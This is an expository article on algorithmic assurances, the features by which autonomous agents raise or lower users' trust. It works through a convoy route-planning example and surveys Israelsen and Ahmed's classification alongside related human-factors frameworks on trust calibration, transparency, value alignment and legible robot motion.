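# Algorithmic assurances: how autonomous systems give users grounds for trust, and how these are classified

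## What is an algorithmic assurance, and what is it for?

An algorithmic assurance is a property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust in it. Examples include a robot stating its chance of finishing a job, a program explaining its recommendation, and a car slowing down well before every bend. Research on assurances draws on robotics, machine learning and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Its practical aim is for people to rely on a machine when it can do the task and not when it can't. Israelsen and Ahmed (2019) surveyed the techniques and gave the field much of its vocabulary in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right*.

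### The convoy example

An unmanned ground vehicle has to lead a small convoy out of a road network quickly, without meeting a hostile pursuer somewhere in the same network. Ground sensors give some idea of where the pursuer is, but they cover only parts of the network, report intermittently and sometimes raise false alarms. At each step the vehicle can go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay where it is.

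The problem is hard because sensing and route choice depend on each other. Some routes let the vehicle locate the pursuer before heading for the exit, but they take a lot of time. Faster routes make capture more likely because the vehicle heads for the exit while still largely guessing where the pursuer is. Chance also affects the vehicle's motion and the pursuer's behaviour, so no route is certain to be safe.

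One way to build the planner is as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the decision-maker never sees the true state of the world directly. The software divides time and space into discrete steps. It keeps a probability for each place where the pursuer might be and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as sensor reports arrive. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every such set of probabilities. The designer also chooses a utility U, a score that is high for quick escapes and low for captures. The ideal policy is the one with the highest average score:

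π* = argmax E[U | π]

In practice the planner computes an approximation to π*, so even a correct program may return a plan that is not the best one.

A human supervisor watches from a distance and has to approve or reject the plan. She does not know in detail how the vehicle arrived at it. She can question the vehicle's actions, set its stance to "aggressive" or "conservative", and pass on intelligence about the pursuer from other sources. She has no independent way to work out whether the proposed route is a good one.

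The *agent* in this example is the software that combines the sensor data and plans the route. More generally, an agent is an artificial system that acts on a goal with some autonomy. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, an earlier version of the survey, lists seven capabilities, including planning, learning and perception. Israelsen counts anything that has at least one of them to some extent as an agent, including a machine that caps bottles. The definition is deliberately broad because a technique that works on a simple machine may also work on a self-driving car.

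Israelsen and Ahmed define *trust* as a psychological state in which someone willingly and securely depends on another party, or becomes vulnerable to it, after considering that party's characteristics. For the supervisor, this means being willing to rely on the planner when the safety of the person in the convoy is at stake. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on reliance and defined trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish this attitude from action. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

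A *trust-related behaviour* is what a user does because of trust or distrust. The supervisor may approve the plan, reject it, or correct the estimate of where the pursuer is. In other settings a user may switch the autonomy off and drive by remote control. An *assurance* is anything about the agent that raises or lowers the user's trust, such as a stated probability of escape, a warning that the sensor data look unusual, or an explanation of an unexpected turn.

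People hand tasks to machines partly to avoid complicated reasoning, so an agent that explained all of its reasoning would defeat part of the purpose. To decide how much an agent should disclose, Israelsen and Ahmed draw on the human-factors researcher Christopher Miller, who treats autonomy as delegation. On this view, a supervisor needs to know whether the agent can do the job within her goals and constraints more than she needs to know exactly how, so a good assurance can be quite short.

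### The trust cycle

Suppose the planner proposes a fast route and reports a 60 per cent chance of escape. That report is an assurance, and it makes the supervisor less willing to rely on the plan, so she rejects it. She switches the stance to conservative and enters a recent sighting of the pursuer. The agent then computes a longer route that passes two sensors first and reports an 85 per cent chance of escape. She approves the plan on the basis of this new assurance. Once the vehicle is moving, each turn she watches is a further assurance, and whether the convoy escapes will affect how she interprets the next report.

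In the trust cycle, an assurance changes the user's trust, which changes what the user does. The user's action then changes what the agent does, and the agent's behaviour supplies the next assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed leave out any trust the agent might have in the user. They also allow for commands unrelated to trust, such as when a supervisor redirects a convoy because the destination has changed.

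An assurance affects a user's behaviour only through her trust. Israelsen stresses this, on the premise that no change in trust can force her to act. The supervisor may see the 85 per cent, believe it, and still refuse. Because assurances work through trust, an agent that stays silent still influences the user. If the planner reports no uncertainty, Israelsen observes, the user may assume it is perfectly confident. After a run of flawed plans, she may instead assume that this one is flawed too.

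An explicit assurance is one that the designer built to affect the user's trust, such as the escape probability. An implicit assurance is a feature that affects trust although nobody designed it to, such as rust holes in the vehicle's panels. Israelsen counts both as assurances because the user reacts to them, usually without knowing which is which.

### Which parts of trust an assurance can reach

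Both versions of the survey use a model of the user's trust from D. Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany, who studied trust in business and online commerce and condensed work from several disciplines into one scheme. The scheme has four components, applied here to agents.

| Component | Meaning | In the convoy example |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition to trust | A general tendency to depend on agents, across many situations | The supervisor has always been wary of automation |
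| Institution-based trust | A belief that rules and circumstances favour success | She believes that her organisation tests vehicles properly |
| Trusting beliefs | A belief that this agent has qualities that benefit the user | She thinks the planner finds good routes |
| Trusting intentions | A willingness to depend on the agent without controlling its every action | She is ready to let the plan run |

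Each component has several parts, and any of them could in principle be the target of an assurance. Israelsen and Ahmed concentrate on three. Competence is the belief that the agent can do the task, predictability is the belief that it will act as expected, and situational normality is the belief that it can handle the present situation. A high escape probability bears mainly on competence. A warning that the sensors are producing strange data bears on situational normality, because the planner may be working outside the conditions it was designed for.

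Their account of the components suggests why they chose these three. Disposition to trust develops from childhood, and institution-based trust largely concerns social and commercial structures. A route planner can do little about either during a mission. Competence and predictability belong to trust between two particular parties, which changes fastest. McKnight and Chervany classify situational normality as part of institution-based trust, but it too can change within minutes, and an agent often has evidence about it that the user lacks.

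The survey's definition of trust mentions benevolence and integrity alongside competence, but its three targets include neither. This omission hardly matters for a route planner, but it matters more for a shopping assistant whose operator earns a commission, because a user could be right about the agent's competence and badly wrong about whose interests it serves.

A more basic worry is that a model of trust between people may not fit machines. Israelsen cites experiments by Tripp and colleagues that compared people's trust in Microsoft Access, a recommendation program and Facebook. Trust in Facebook was more like trust in a person, while trust in Access fitted better with a separate set of concepts for technical systems, in which "functionality" replaces competence. Israelsen considers the difference negligible in practice. That seems fair for competence, which is nearly the same as functionality,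 and the survey's narrow choice of targets avoids the parts of the model where the analogy is weakest.

### What assurances are meant to prevent

People are good at judging one another's abilities from small samples. Someone who sees a colleague reverse a lorry into a tight yard can guess fairly well what else that colleague can drive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that this kind of inference does not carry over to AI systems. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) take up his point in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* and add that autonomous systems generally cannot report the limits of their own competence, although people expect this of anyone they work with. A user who can neither infer those limits nor learn them from the system will tend to rely on it at the wrong times.

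Lee and See give examples of both kinds of error. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. But in paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

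The standard names for these errors come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. *Misuse* is overreliance, when a user depends on the machine but should not. *Disuse* is underreliance, as when a user switches an agent off too early or ignores capabilities that would have helped. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a more recent conference paper on AI agents in time-pressured decisions, applies these terms to "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

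Parasuraman and Riley's third term, *abuse*, has shifted in meaning. They used it for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator is left with whatever the automation doesn't do. Such decisions can promote misuse and disuse. Israelsen and Ahmed redefine abuse as an inappropriate choice to deploy an agent in a certain context; the 2017 version gives the example of flying a quadcopter under water. They expect assurances to steer users away from misuse, disuse and abuse. This is reasonable for abuse in the newer sense, because a warning can stop a user from sending a machine where it cannot work, but it is too much to expect for abuse in the older sense. If a manager has given one supervisor twenty convoys to watch, a better report from each planner may help her a little, but it cannot prevent a decision the manager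 has already made.

The user should instead have calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the agent can do in the situation at hand. Lee and See take the idea from the human-factors researcher Bonnie Muir, who applied it to machines in 1987. If trust T and capability C are both put on a scale from 0 to 1, trust is calibrated when T = C. Overtrust is T > C, and distrust, as Lee and See use the word, is T < C.

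They also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows changes in capability. The convoy planner might succeed on 90 per cent of easy networks and 30 per cent of hard ones, with the two kinds equally common. If the supervisor's trust is always 0.6, it matches the planner's average success rate, but she distrusts the planner on easy networks and overtrusts it on hard ones. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system. For example, a supervisor might trust the route planning but doubt the sensor data it uses. An assurance therefore has to differ between the cases where the agent will succeed and those where it will fail.

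Researchers disagree about whether trust is the right thing to calibrate. In *The more you know*, a study of highly automated driving, Kraus and colleagues (2019) describe calibrated trust as a condition shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. Israelsen and Ahmed think designers should aim directly at behaviour. They cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues, who gave people feedback on how well a system was performing. Self-reported trust tended to rise, but participants' behaviour towards the system did not reflect it. This is unsurprising given Lee and See's chain from belief to behaviour, because workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what an operator does. The chain also counts against treating calibrated trust and correct use as one condition, since a supervisor can judge her planner perfectly and still be too busy to use it. Israelsen and Ahmed have the stronger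 argument about the goal, though an assurance can only achieve that goal by influencing trust.

### Where the term comes from

Thomas Sheridan and Robert Hennessy were perhaps the first to use "assurance" for something that passes between a machine and its user, in a 1984 workshop report on supervisory control, where a person oversees a machine that carries out the task. Lee and See also credit Sheridan with the underlying idea that trust may govern how people relate to automation much as it governs how they relate to each other.

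Research on online shopping also produced similar concepts. In 2001, McKnight and Chervany described "web vendor interventions", steps a seller can take to win a customer's trust. Corritore and colleagues called the relevant properties of a website "trust cues". In both cases the customer trusts the vendor and the website only carries the signals, whereas a convoy supervisor has to trust the system that is sending them. Lee and See came closer to the present meaning in 2004 with "display characteristics", the ways an automated system communicates information to its operator.

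Lillard and colleagues formally defined assurances for autonomous systems in 2015. Several of them worked on a University of Colorado Boulder project. Its page, *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, describes a closed loop between user and agent, applies the word "assurance" to the feedback in it, and says engineers should design the loop to foster trust. In 2017, Israelsen widened the definition to any property or behaviour that affects trust, explicitly including those that may lower it. This changed the aim from winning trust to getting the right amount of it. Israelsen also noticed that researchers who measured users' trust had mostly studied features that weren't designed to affect it, while many who built explanations and interpretable models had never tested their effect on trust. The 2019 survey kept the broad definition and arranged the techniques by how deeply each is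 built into the agent.

Engineers who verify and certify systems use the word "assurance" in a different sense. Israelsen and Ahmed therefore call an assurance "soft" if it is meant to affect a user's trust and reliance, and this is what they mean by "assurance" alone. A "hard" assurance is structured evidence, such as a proof or test results, that a system meets its specification, and it is usually meant for a certifier.

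## By which properties can assurances be classified?

Israelsen and Ahmed list several properties by which assurances differ, to help designers choose among them. They organise their 2019 survey by only one, the level of integration, which is how much the agent depends on the assurance to function. They define the others briefly and leave many questions about them open.

### The other properties in the 2019 survey

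The *information source* is the knowledge about people on which an assurance rests. It may come from cognitive science or from observing the user. People tend to give recent events too much weight, so a designer might have the planner display its record over fifty missions instead of its latest result. A planner could also log which routes the supervisor rejects and give more detail when it next proposes a similar one. In 2019 Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no agent in research on the trust cycle that observed its user's responses to assurances and adapted to them.

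An assurance also has a *source*, the capability of the agent that it concerns, and a *target*, the part of the user's trust that it should affect. Israelsen and Ahmed name assurances by this pair, so the 85 per cent chance of escape is a "planning-competence" assurance. A warning about strange sensor data has perception as its source and situational normality as its target. Seven capabilities and three targets give 21 possible pairs, and Israelsen and Ahmed suggest searching the literature for gaps. For example, they ask whether anyone has developed a satisfactory assurance with learning as its source and situational normality as its target. A planner that had learned from past missions might provide one by reporting that the current road network is unlike any it met on those missions.

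The pairs are not always easy to assign. The escape probability depends on both the plan and the estimate of where the pursuer is, and Israelsen (2017) asks where planning ends and reasoning begins. Targets can be unclear too. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest that legible robot motion is a "motion-predictability" assurance, but Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility from predictability in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*. A legible movement helps an observer work out a goal she doesn't know, while a predictable one matches what she expects given a goal she does know. If the vehicle swings wide early to signal that it is heading for the north exit, this helps a supervisor who doesn't know which exit it will take, but one who already knows may wonder why it left the shortest path.

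Israelsen and Ahmed define *component* and *composite* assurances in two slightly different ways. At first, a component assurance links one capability to one part of trust, and a composite assurance links several capabilities to one part. Later, a component assurance may have several targets, and a composite is any combination of component assurances into one. For example, a score might merge two checks on the same planner, such as how favourable the expected outcomes are and how well the planning method copes with a given network. This score involves only one capability, so it is composite only under the later definition. The later definition also better fits their main example, Matthew Aitken's proposal to combine five assessments of an agent into a single measure of "machine self-confidence", which might run from −1 (no confidence in success) to 1 (complete confidence).

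A single number is quick to read but gives the supervisor less detail. If the score drops, she can't tell whether to look for better intelligence about the pursuer or to reject the route. Israelsen and Ahmed leave open whether a composite has the same effect as its components given together.

A *telling* assurance is the same for every user, while a *tutoring* assurance adapts to the user's characteristics and experience and helps her learn over time how far to trust the agent. For example, a tutoring planner might start a new supervisor on easy road networks, move her on to ones where it often fails, and shorten its reports as her judgement improves. In 2019 Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring users in a trust relationship, and suggested looking to educational software for ideas. Mazzola and colleagues cite work on explanations that vary with the listener, such as a simple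 version for everyday users and a detailed one for developers. These explanations adapt to the user, but they don't necessarily help her get better at judging the robot.

The last property is how the agent expresses the assurance. The *medium* is the sense through which the user receives it, and the *method* is the form it takes. Israelsen gives the example of a plot, which people usually see but someone could describe aloud to a blind user. The planner could give its 85 per cent as a figure, a bar or a spoken sentence. If the supervisor is wearing ear protection, the spoken sentence has no effect on her trust. Israelsen therefore recommends some redundancy, as when people speak and gesture at the same time. Mazzola and colleagues note that large language models now let robots explain themselves fluently in words, but that the explanations can be long enough to disrupt the task and may not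 reflect how the robot reached its decision. They suggest combining words with bodily cues and graphics.

### Explicit and implicit assurances

Whether an assurance is explicit or implicit depends on why the designer included a feature. Israelsen's example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a red lens for an eye. If HAL's makers chose the lens because it was cheap, and users find it suspicious and trust HAL less, the lens is an implicit assurance, a side effect of a decision about cost. If they chose red because several studies showed that people trust advanced agents with red sensors more than ones with similarly shaped green sensors, the same lens is an explicit assurance.

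Users cannot see this difference, and even an expert could not find it by examining HAL. Finding it would take a record of the designer's reasons, which can be mixed or can change. If the makers picked the lens because it was cheap and tested well, Israelsen's definition doesn't clearly settle whether it is implicit or explicit. If they picked it for its cost and kept it in the next model because customers liked it, the same part is implicit in one model and explicit in the next.

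Israelsen faces a version of this problem when he sorts the literature. He concedes that a researcher who finds that reliability affects trust is arguably studying an explicit assurance, but he classifies such work under implicit assurances, saying that he is following the researcher's intent. His classification therefore depends on why a researcher studied a feature rather than why a designer built it.

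The distinction doesn't help predict what a supervisor will do, but it still helps designers notice features whose effect on trust nobody has considered. Israelsen and Ahmed describe a wheeled robot whose carefully designed planning assurance fails because old tyres or a large tool on the front make it look unsafe.

### Four quadrants of research

In 2017 Israelsen organised his survey by combining the explicit–implicit distinction with a second one, based on how researchers treated trust. In *formal* work, researchers use a model of human trust and gather data from users to measure the effect of an assurance. In *informal* work, they refer to trust or to related ideas such as interpretability, but gather no such data.

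| | Implicit assurances | Explicit assurances |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal treatment of trust** | Quadrant I: experiments on how existing features, such as reliability, affect trust | Quadrant II: assurances that researchers designed and tested on users |
| **Informal treatment of trust** | Quadrant IV: work on safer or more self-aware agents, with no direct interest in users' trust | Quadrant III: explanations and interpretable models without tests of their effect on trust |

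In his conclusion, Israelsen writes that the ultimate goal is a sufficient set of assurances in Quadrant III, which he describes as "designed and experimentally verified". His own definitions place these in Quadrant II, so "III" is evidently a slip.

The quadrants classify research, so an assurance can move between them without changing. A method for computing the chance of escape would be in Quadrant III when first published and in Quadrant II once somebody had tested it on supervisors. The line between formal and informal is also blurred, because formal work has to meet two conditions and a study may meet only one. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles on trust between people and robots. Ten gave no definition of trust, and six used Lee and See's. Researchers who measure trust without defining it have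 data from users but may have no model of what they measured.

Israelsen and Ahmed dropped the quadrants in 2019. The quadrants were useful for finding where user studies were missing, but they gave engineers little guidance about what to build or when. Israelsen and Ahmed found integration the easiest way to compare practical approaches, and arranged the designed assurances in the literature into seven classes by level of integration. An engineer must plan for an integral assurance early, because the agent depends on it, but can add a supplemental one much later. Assurances at a similar level of integration also tend to have similar effects on users.

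### Two definitions of an assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed's 2019 survey defines algorithmic assurances in two ways. The abstract defines them as programmed components of an agent that are "expressly designed to calibrate user trust", but the body uses the broad definition, which includes anything about the agent that affects trust.

The escape probability satisfies both definitions. The abstract's definition excludes rust holes and the cheap version of HAL's lens, because nobody designed them to affect trust. It also excludes the version that HAL's makers chose to win trust, because a lens is not a programmed component. Read strictly, it also excludes a soothing voice that a manufacturer adds to make people trust the planner whether or not that trust is warranted. The voice is programmed and deliberate, but its purpose is to raise trust, not to calibrate it. The definition in the body includes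 all of these.

The narrow definition, given in the abstract, may also include something that the broad one leaves out. If a designer writes a warning to calibrate trust and no supervisor ever notices it, the warning still meets the narrow definition, which depends only on the designer's intent. It may not meet the broad definition, because it has never changed anyone's trust.

Israelsen and Ahmed switch between the two readings. They present their seven classes as kinds of designed assurance, but the last covers what users work out for themselves, partly by watching how well the agent performs. Under that class they discuss an experiment by Riley in which students and professional pilots chose whether to use an automated aid of varying reliability. In 2017 Israelsen had put the same experiment in Quadrant I, with the implicit assurances.

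The broad definition is better for understanding users, but almost anything about a machine can qualify, and whether it does may depend on the observer. The definition also fits badly with Israelsen's claim that assurances cannot exist without a source capability, since it counts rust as an assurance, and rust comes from none of the seven capabilities. The narrow definition describes what a designer can plan, but the term "explicit assurance" already describes most of this.

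### Rival schemes

Lee and See classify the grounds on which people trust automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. The supervisor might trust the planner because her convoys usually escape, because she knows it gives great weight to avoiding capture, or because engineers built it to protect passengers. Performance covers both ability and predictability, which Israelsen and Ahmed treat as separate targets. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, which is not among their three targets.

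Lee and See also describe how people infer one ground for trust from another. After many good routes, the supervisor may infer that the planner's method is sound, and from the method, what its designers wanted. Trust can be quite stable when it rests on several grounds but is fragile when it rests on only one. A label such as "planning-competence" omits these inferences, so it may understate how many grounds for trust a single assurance supports.

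*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) classifies the information on an agent's interface into three levels. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, such as a left turn towards the north exit. Level 2 covers its reasoning and constraints, such as a sensor report from the direct road. Level 3 covers predicted outcomes and their uncertainty, such as the 85 per cent chance of escape. A user does not always need all three levels, and in a hurry the supervisor might manage with the proposed turn and the chance of escape. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a user who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less.

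Assurances at the same level can have different effects. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which updates the model, describes two experiments much like the convoy example, in which participants guided simulated robotic vehicles while a software agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. The researchers varied only the Level 2 information. In the first experiment, participants knew nothing about the proposed new route. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, they chose routes better and were less complacent than when it gave none. When it also stated how old the information was, they did about as poorly as with no reason, yet reported more trust than with the reason alone. The age of a report may have been hard to interpret. In the second experiment, participants knew about both routes, and the reasons seemed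 to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone. This is some evidence for tutoring assurances, because the same explanation can suit one supervisor and mislead another.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) presents a framework by Lyons as the main alternative to Chen's levels. Lyons's framework includes what an agent communicates about its human partner, such as its estimate of that person's state or of who is doing which task. For example, a planner might report that its supervisor seems overloaded. Chen's 2014 levels cover only the agent's own actions, reasoning and predictions, but the 2018 update adds teamwork and two-way communication.

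Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, come closest to the broad definition of an assurance. They classify *trustworthiness cues*, meaning any information within a system that can contribute to a user's judgement of trust. A cue may come from the AI's output, from information available to users about how the AI works and its development, or from the design of the interaction, including the look of the interface. They also distinguish *relevant* cues, which reflect the ability, benevolent intention or sound process of the underlying model. Relevant cues can be intrinsic to the model and its development, like an accuracy figure, or extrinsic, like an audit or other users' reviews.

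An assurance's relevance is independent of whether it is explicit or implicit. A lens colour that HAL's makers chose because it tested well is explicit but irrelevant to whether HAL reasons soundly. If the convoy vehicle hesitates whenever its sensor reports conflict, the hesitation is probably implicit, yet it is highly relevant. For a supervisor deciding what to pay attention to, relevance is more useful than the explicit–implicit distinction.

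Liao and Sundar also address the problem that users cannot see a designer's intention. They call a cue *warranted* if its creator uses it truthfully, it is relevant, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. To discourage deception, they borrow from theories of costly signalling, which hold that a signal is more reliable when it is too difficult to send for those who lack the advertised quality. They want the industry to favour *expensive* cues, such as certification by an established review board, over an accuracy figure that is easy to display. They concede that this could marginalise smaller firms. Expense is also an imperfect guide to honesty, because a rich company with a poor planner can pay for thorough documentation, though it would find it harder to obtain a long run of good audits.

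### Five convoy assurances classified

The table applies the survey's properties to five assurances that the convoy supervisor might encounter. The practice missions adapt to the plans she approves and rejects, and teach her which road networks the planner can handle. The vehicle slows before blind junctions because it cannot turn safely at speed, and it would perform worse if it didn't. Neither the slowing nor the rust has an information source in the survey's sense, because nobody designed them to affect trust.

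| Property | Escape probability on screen | Spoken overall confidence rating | Adaptive practice missions | Slowing before blind junctions | Rust holes in the panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information source | Research on how people read probabilities | Research on how much people can take in | Observation of the supervisor's decisions | None | None |
| Source capability | Planning | Planning and perception | Planning | Motion | None |
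| Target part of trust | Competence | Competence | Situational normality | Predictability | Competence |
| Component or composite | Component | Composite | Component | Component | Neither, as it has no source capability |
| Telling or tutoring | Telling | Telling | Tutoring | Telling | Telling |
| Medium | Sight | Sound | Sight | Sight | Sight |
| Method | Number | Phrase | Series of simulated missions | Movement | Appearance |
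| Explicit or implicit | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| Integration | Supplemental | Supplemental | Supplemental | Integral | Supplemental |

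## How deeply can an assurance be built into an agent?

*Integral* assurances, at one end of Israelsen and Ahmed's scale of integration, are those the agent needs to work properly. Without the rule that makes it slow down on unfamiliar roads, the convoy vehicle would drive differently and probably crash more. *Supplemental* assurances, at the other end, include the escape probability on the supervisor's screen. The vehicle would follow the same route without it.

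Engineers must decide what a planner optimises, or what kind of model it uses, before they build it, but they can add a display to a finished vehicle. Israelsen and Ahmed expect late additions to be weaker. In their view, designers build integral assurances to come as close as possible to guaranteeing certain effects on trust and use, while supplemental assurances only encourage appropriate use and depend more on how the user responds.

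The seven classes, ordered from most integral to most supplemental, are value alignment, interpretable models, human-like behaviour, user interaction, self-assessment, information visualisation and user assessment. Each class spans a range of the scale, and each individual assurance falls at one point on it.

### Value alignment

An agent that wants what its user wants can earn trust just by acting. Let U_A(a, s) be the agent's score for action a in situation s, and U_H(a, s) the score the user would give it. In the ideal case, for every situation s,

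argmax_a U_A(a, s) = argmax_a U_H(a, s)

so the best action under the agent's own utility function is also the best under the user's. Suppose the planner scores the direct road 80 and the detour 90, while the supervisor would score them 2 and 7. The numbers are far apart, but both favour the detour, so the condition holds. If the planner scored the roads 80 and 79 and the supervisor 79 and 80, the numbers would almost match and the vehicle would still take the wrong road. Israelsen and Ahmed also call values aligned when the two functions are approximately equal, which is a different requirement and, as this example shows, not always a sufficient one.

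In practice, nobody can write down U_H completely. A designer who tests a planner only in dry weather may forget to penalise fords. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, therefore treat the reward a designer specifies as noisy evidence of what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. In other situations, the agent must allow that she may have wanted something else.

Cautious driving is the survey's clearest case of alignment that a user can see. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, trained a quadrotor and a radio-controlled car to avoid obstacles using camera images. They trained several neural networks on different samples of the same data and used the spread of the networks' outputs as a measure of uncertainty. The software then computed a pessimistic collision probability,

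P = L(m + λσ), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y))

Here m is the average output, σ is its standard deviation and λ sets the level of caution. The planner added a penalty to the cost of each possible manoeuvre, equal to P times a multiple of the squared speed. If m = −2 and λ = 1, P is about 0.18 on a familiar road with σ = 0.5 and about 0.73 on an unfamiliar road with σ = 3. The average prediction is the same on both roads, but the penalty for a given speed is about four times as high on the unfamiliar one, so the vehicle slows down.

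If a vehicle drove slowly everywhere, its speed would give its supervisor no information. Kahn and colleagues checked this in simulation by replacing the uncertainty term with a constant. Small constants made training no safer, and a large one made it safer only by badly reducing performance, so the slowing depended on the surroundings. On the real car, the method cut crashes above 0.6 metres per second by 13 per cent at similar overall performance, though they ran each version only twice.

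The convoy supervisor could learn to read the vehicle's speed as a sign of how familiar the road is to it. Israelsen and Ahmed describe the slowing as an assurance signal, but Kahn and colleagues counted collisions and did not measure trust. The signal also fails in the worst case, because a vehicle with over-optimistic uncertainty estimates would not slow down before a crash. Kahn and colleagues warn that such estimates can lead to catastrophic failures.

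The technique has since moved to larger vehicles. In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues gave a student racing car a classifier that sorts the track ahead into seven types, from a hard left to a hard right. When it cannot separate types, it can assign belief to a set of them, such as "medium or hard left". The classifier was right on 76 per cent of test images, against 68 per cent for a conventional network, and most of its errors confused neighbouring types. Its uncertainty was clearly higher on 268 images made deliberately confusing with fallen or randomly placed cones. The car's controller scales down the requested speed when the classifier is uncertain. *An Uncertainty-Weighted Decision Transformer for Navigation in Dense, Complex Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies a similar idea to a simulated roundabout and reports fewer collisions and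 shorter crossing times than the methods it was compared with, so caution need not make a vehicle slower overall.

### Interpretable models

A user can also judge an agent by reading the model it uses to decide. Israelsen and Ahmed reserve "interpretable" for models that people can follow directly. An explanation given afterward may make a decision understandable without describing how the agent reached it.

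Designers can compare existing types of model and choose the most readable, or build readability in with the help of experts. Huysmans and colleagues took the first approach, testing decision trees, decision tables and two kinds of rules on users. Trees and tables tended to be easier to interpret, but the best format depended on the question. Trees and tables were better suited to questions about one case, such as how the model classifies a particular loan applicant, than to questions about the whole model, such as whether applicants with high incomes are generally more likely to succeed.

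In the survey's convoy example, the vehicle makes an unexpected turn, and the supervisor looks up the branch of the decision tree that produced the turn. She finds that the vehicle was not equipped for the road she would have chosen. She corrects her view of its competence and can predict the turn next time.

But tracing one turn explains only that turn, and it may leave her thinking she understands the whole tree when she has read a single branch. The tree's inputs can also be as obscure as before. If a branch reads "turn left if the chance that the pursuer is on the east road exceeds 30 per cent", she can follow the rule without knowing whether the 30 per cent is sound.

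Israelsen and Ahmed cite several cases in machine learning where readable models perform no worse than others, although people often assume they do. They see the real drawback as the labour involved, because experts usually have to craft such a model for one task and can't easily transfer it to another. It may also take an expert to read the model. Jovanovic and colleagues, for example, simplified a predictive model by using medical diagnostic codes to group related conditions, but the groups mean little to someone who doesn't know the codes.

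### Human-like behaviour

People infer one another's intentions from movement, and robots can exploit this. The previous section distinguished legible movement, which reveals an unknown goal, from predictable movement, which fits a known one. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) turned this distinction into a method for planning motion.

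They assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently, for example by the shortest path. An observer who sees part of a movement asks how efficient it would be for each possible goal. In a simplified form of their model,

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp(−detour to G)

where the detour is the length already travelled, plus the shortest remaining distance to G, minus the shortest distance from the start. Suppose the convoy could be heading for a north or an east exit, both equally likely at first, with distances in kilometres. If the vehicle takes the shortest road north, the detour so far might be 0 for the north exit and 0.4 for the east exit, which makes north only 60 per cent likely. If it swings wide, the detours might be 0.5 and 2, and north becomes 82 per cent likely. The longer route is the clearer one.

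The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G* along the way, with a weight f(t) that favours early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The planner starts from an efficient path and gradually bends it to raise this score. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same measure with a generative model that lets designers choose how expressive a movement is.

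Dragan and Srinivasa tested their method on 432 people recruited online. Some watched a video of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two neighbouring objects, and stopped it once they knew which object was the target. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded fast, correct answers, compared with 5.73 for predictable paths and about 2.5 for random guessing. The effect was real but small, and it was weakest for the human, perhaps because people have firm expectations of how humans move. This fits poorly with a class named after human-like behaviour, since the exaggerated reach comes from the mathematics rather than from copying people.

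Exaggerating a movement also helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa made the robot's path depart further and further from the efficient one. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. When they stopped the most exaggerated movement halfway, viewers were less confident about the goal than when it was moderately exaggerated, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap how inefficient the planner can make the path, and call the permitted range a "trust region".

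A convoy route is a series of turns rather than a single arm movement. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) covers methods that make whole plans legible, such as steering a planner's search with weighted estimates of the distance to each goal. But a clear signal is a drawback for the convoy if the pursuer is also watching. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by planning legible or deliberately illegible motion for several observers at once.

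Legible motion can mislead even a friendly observer. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier findings that such motion can increase trust, comfort and perceived safety. But knowing that the vehicle is heading north doesn't tell a supervisor whether north is safe. If the clear movement still raises her trust in the vehicle's competence, that trust becomes less well calibrated.

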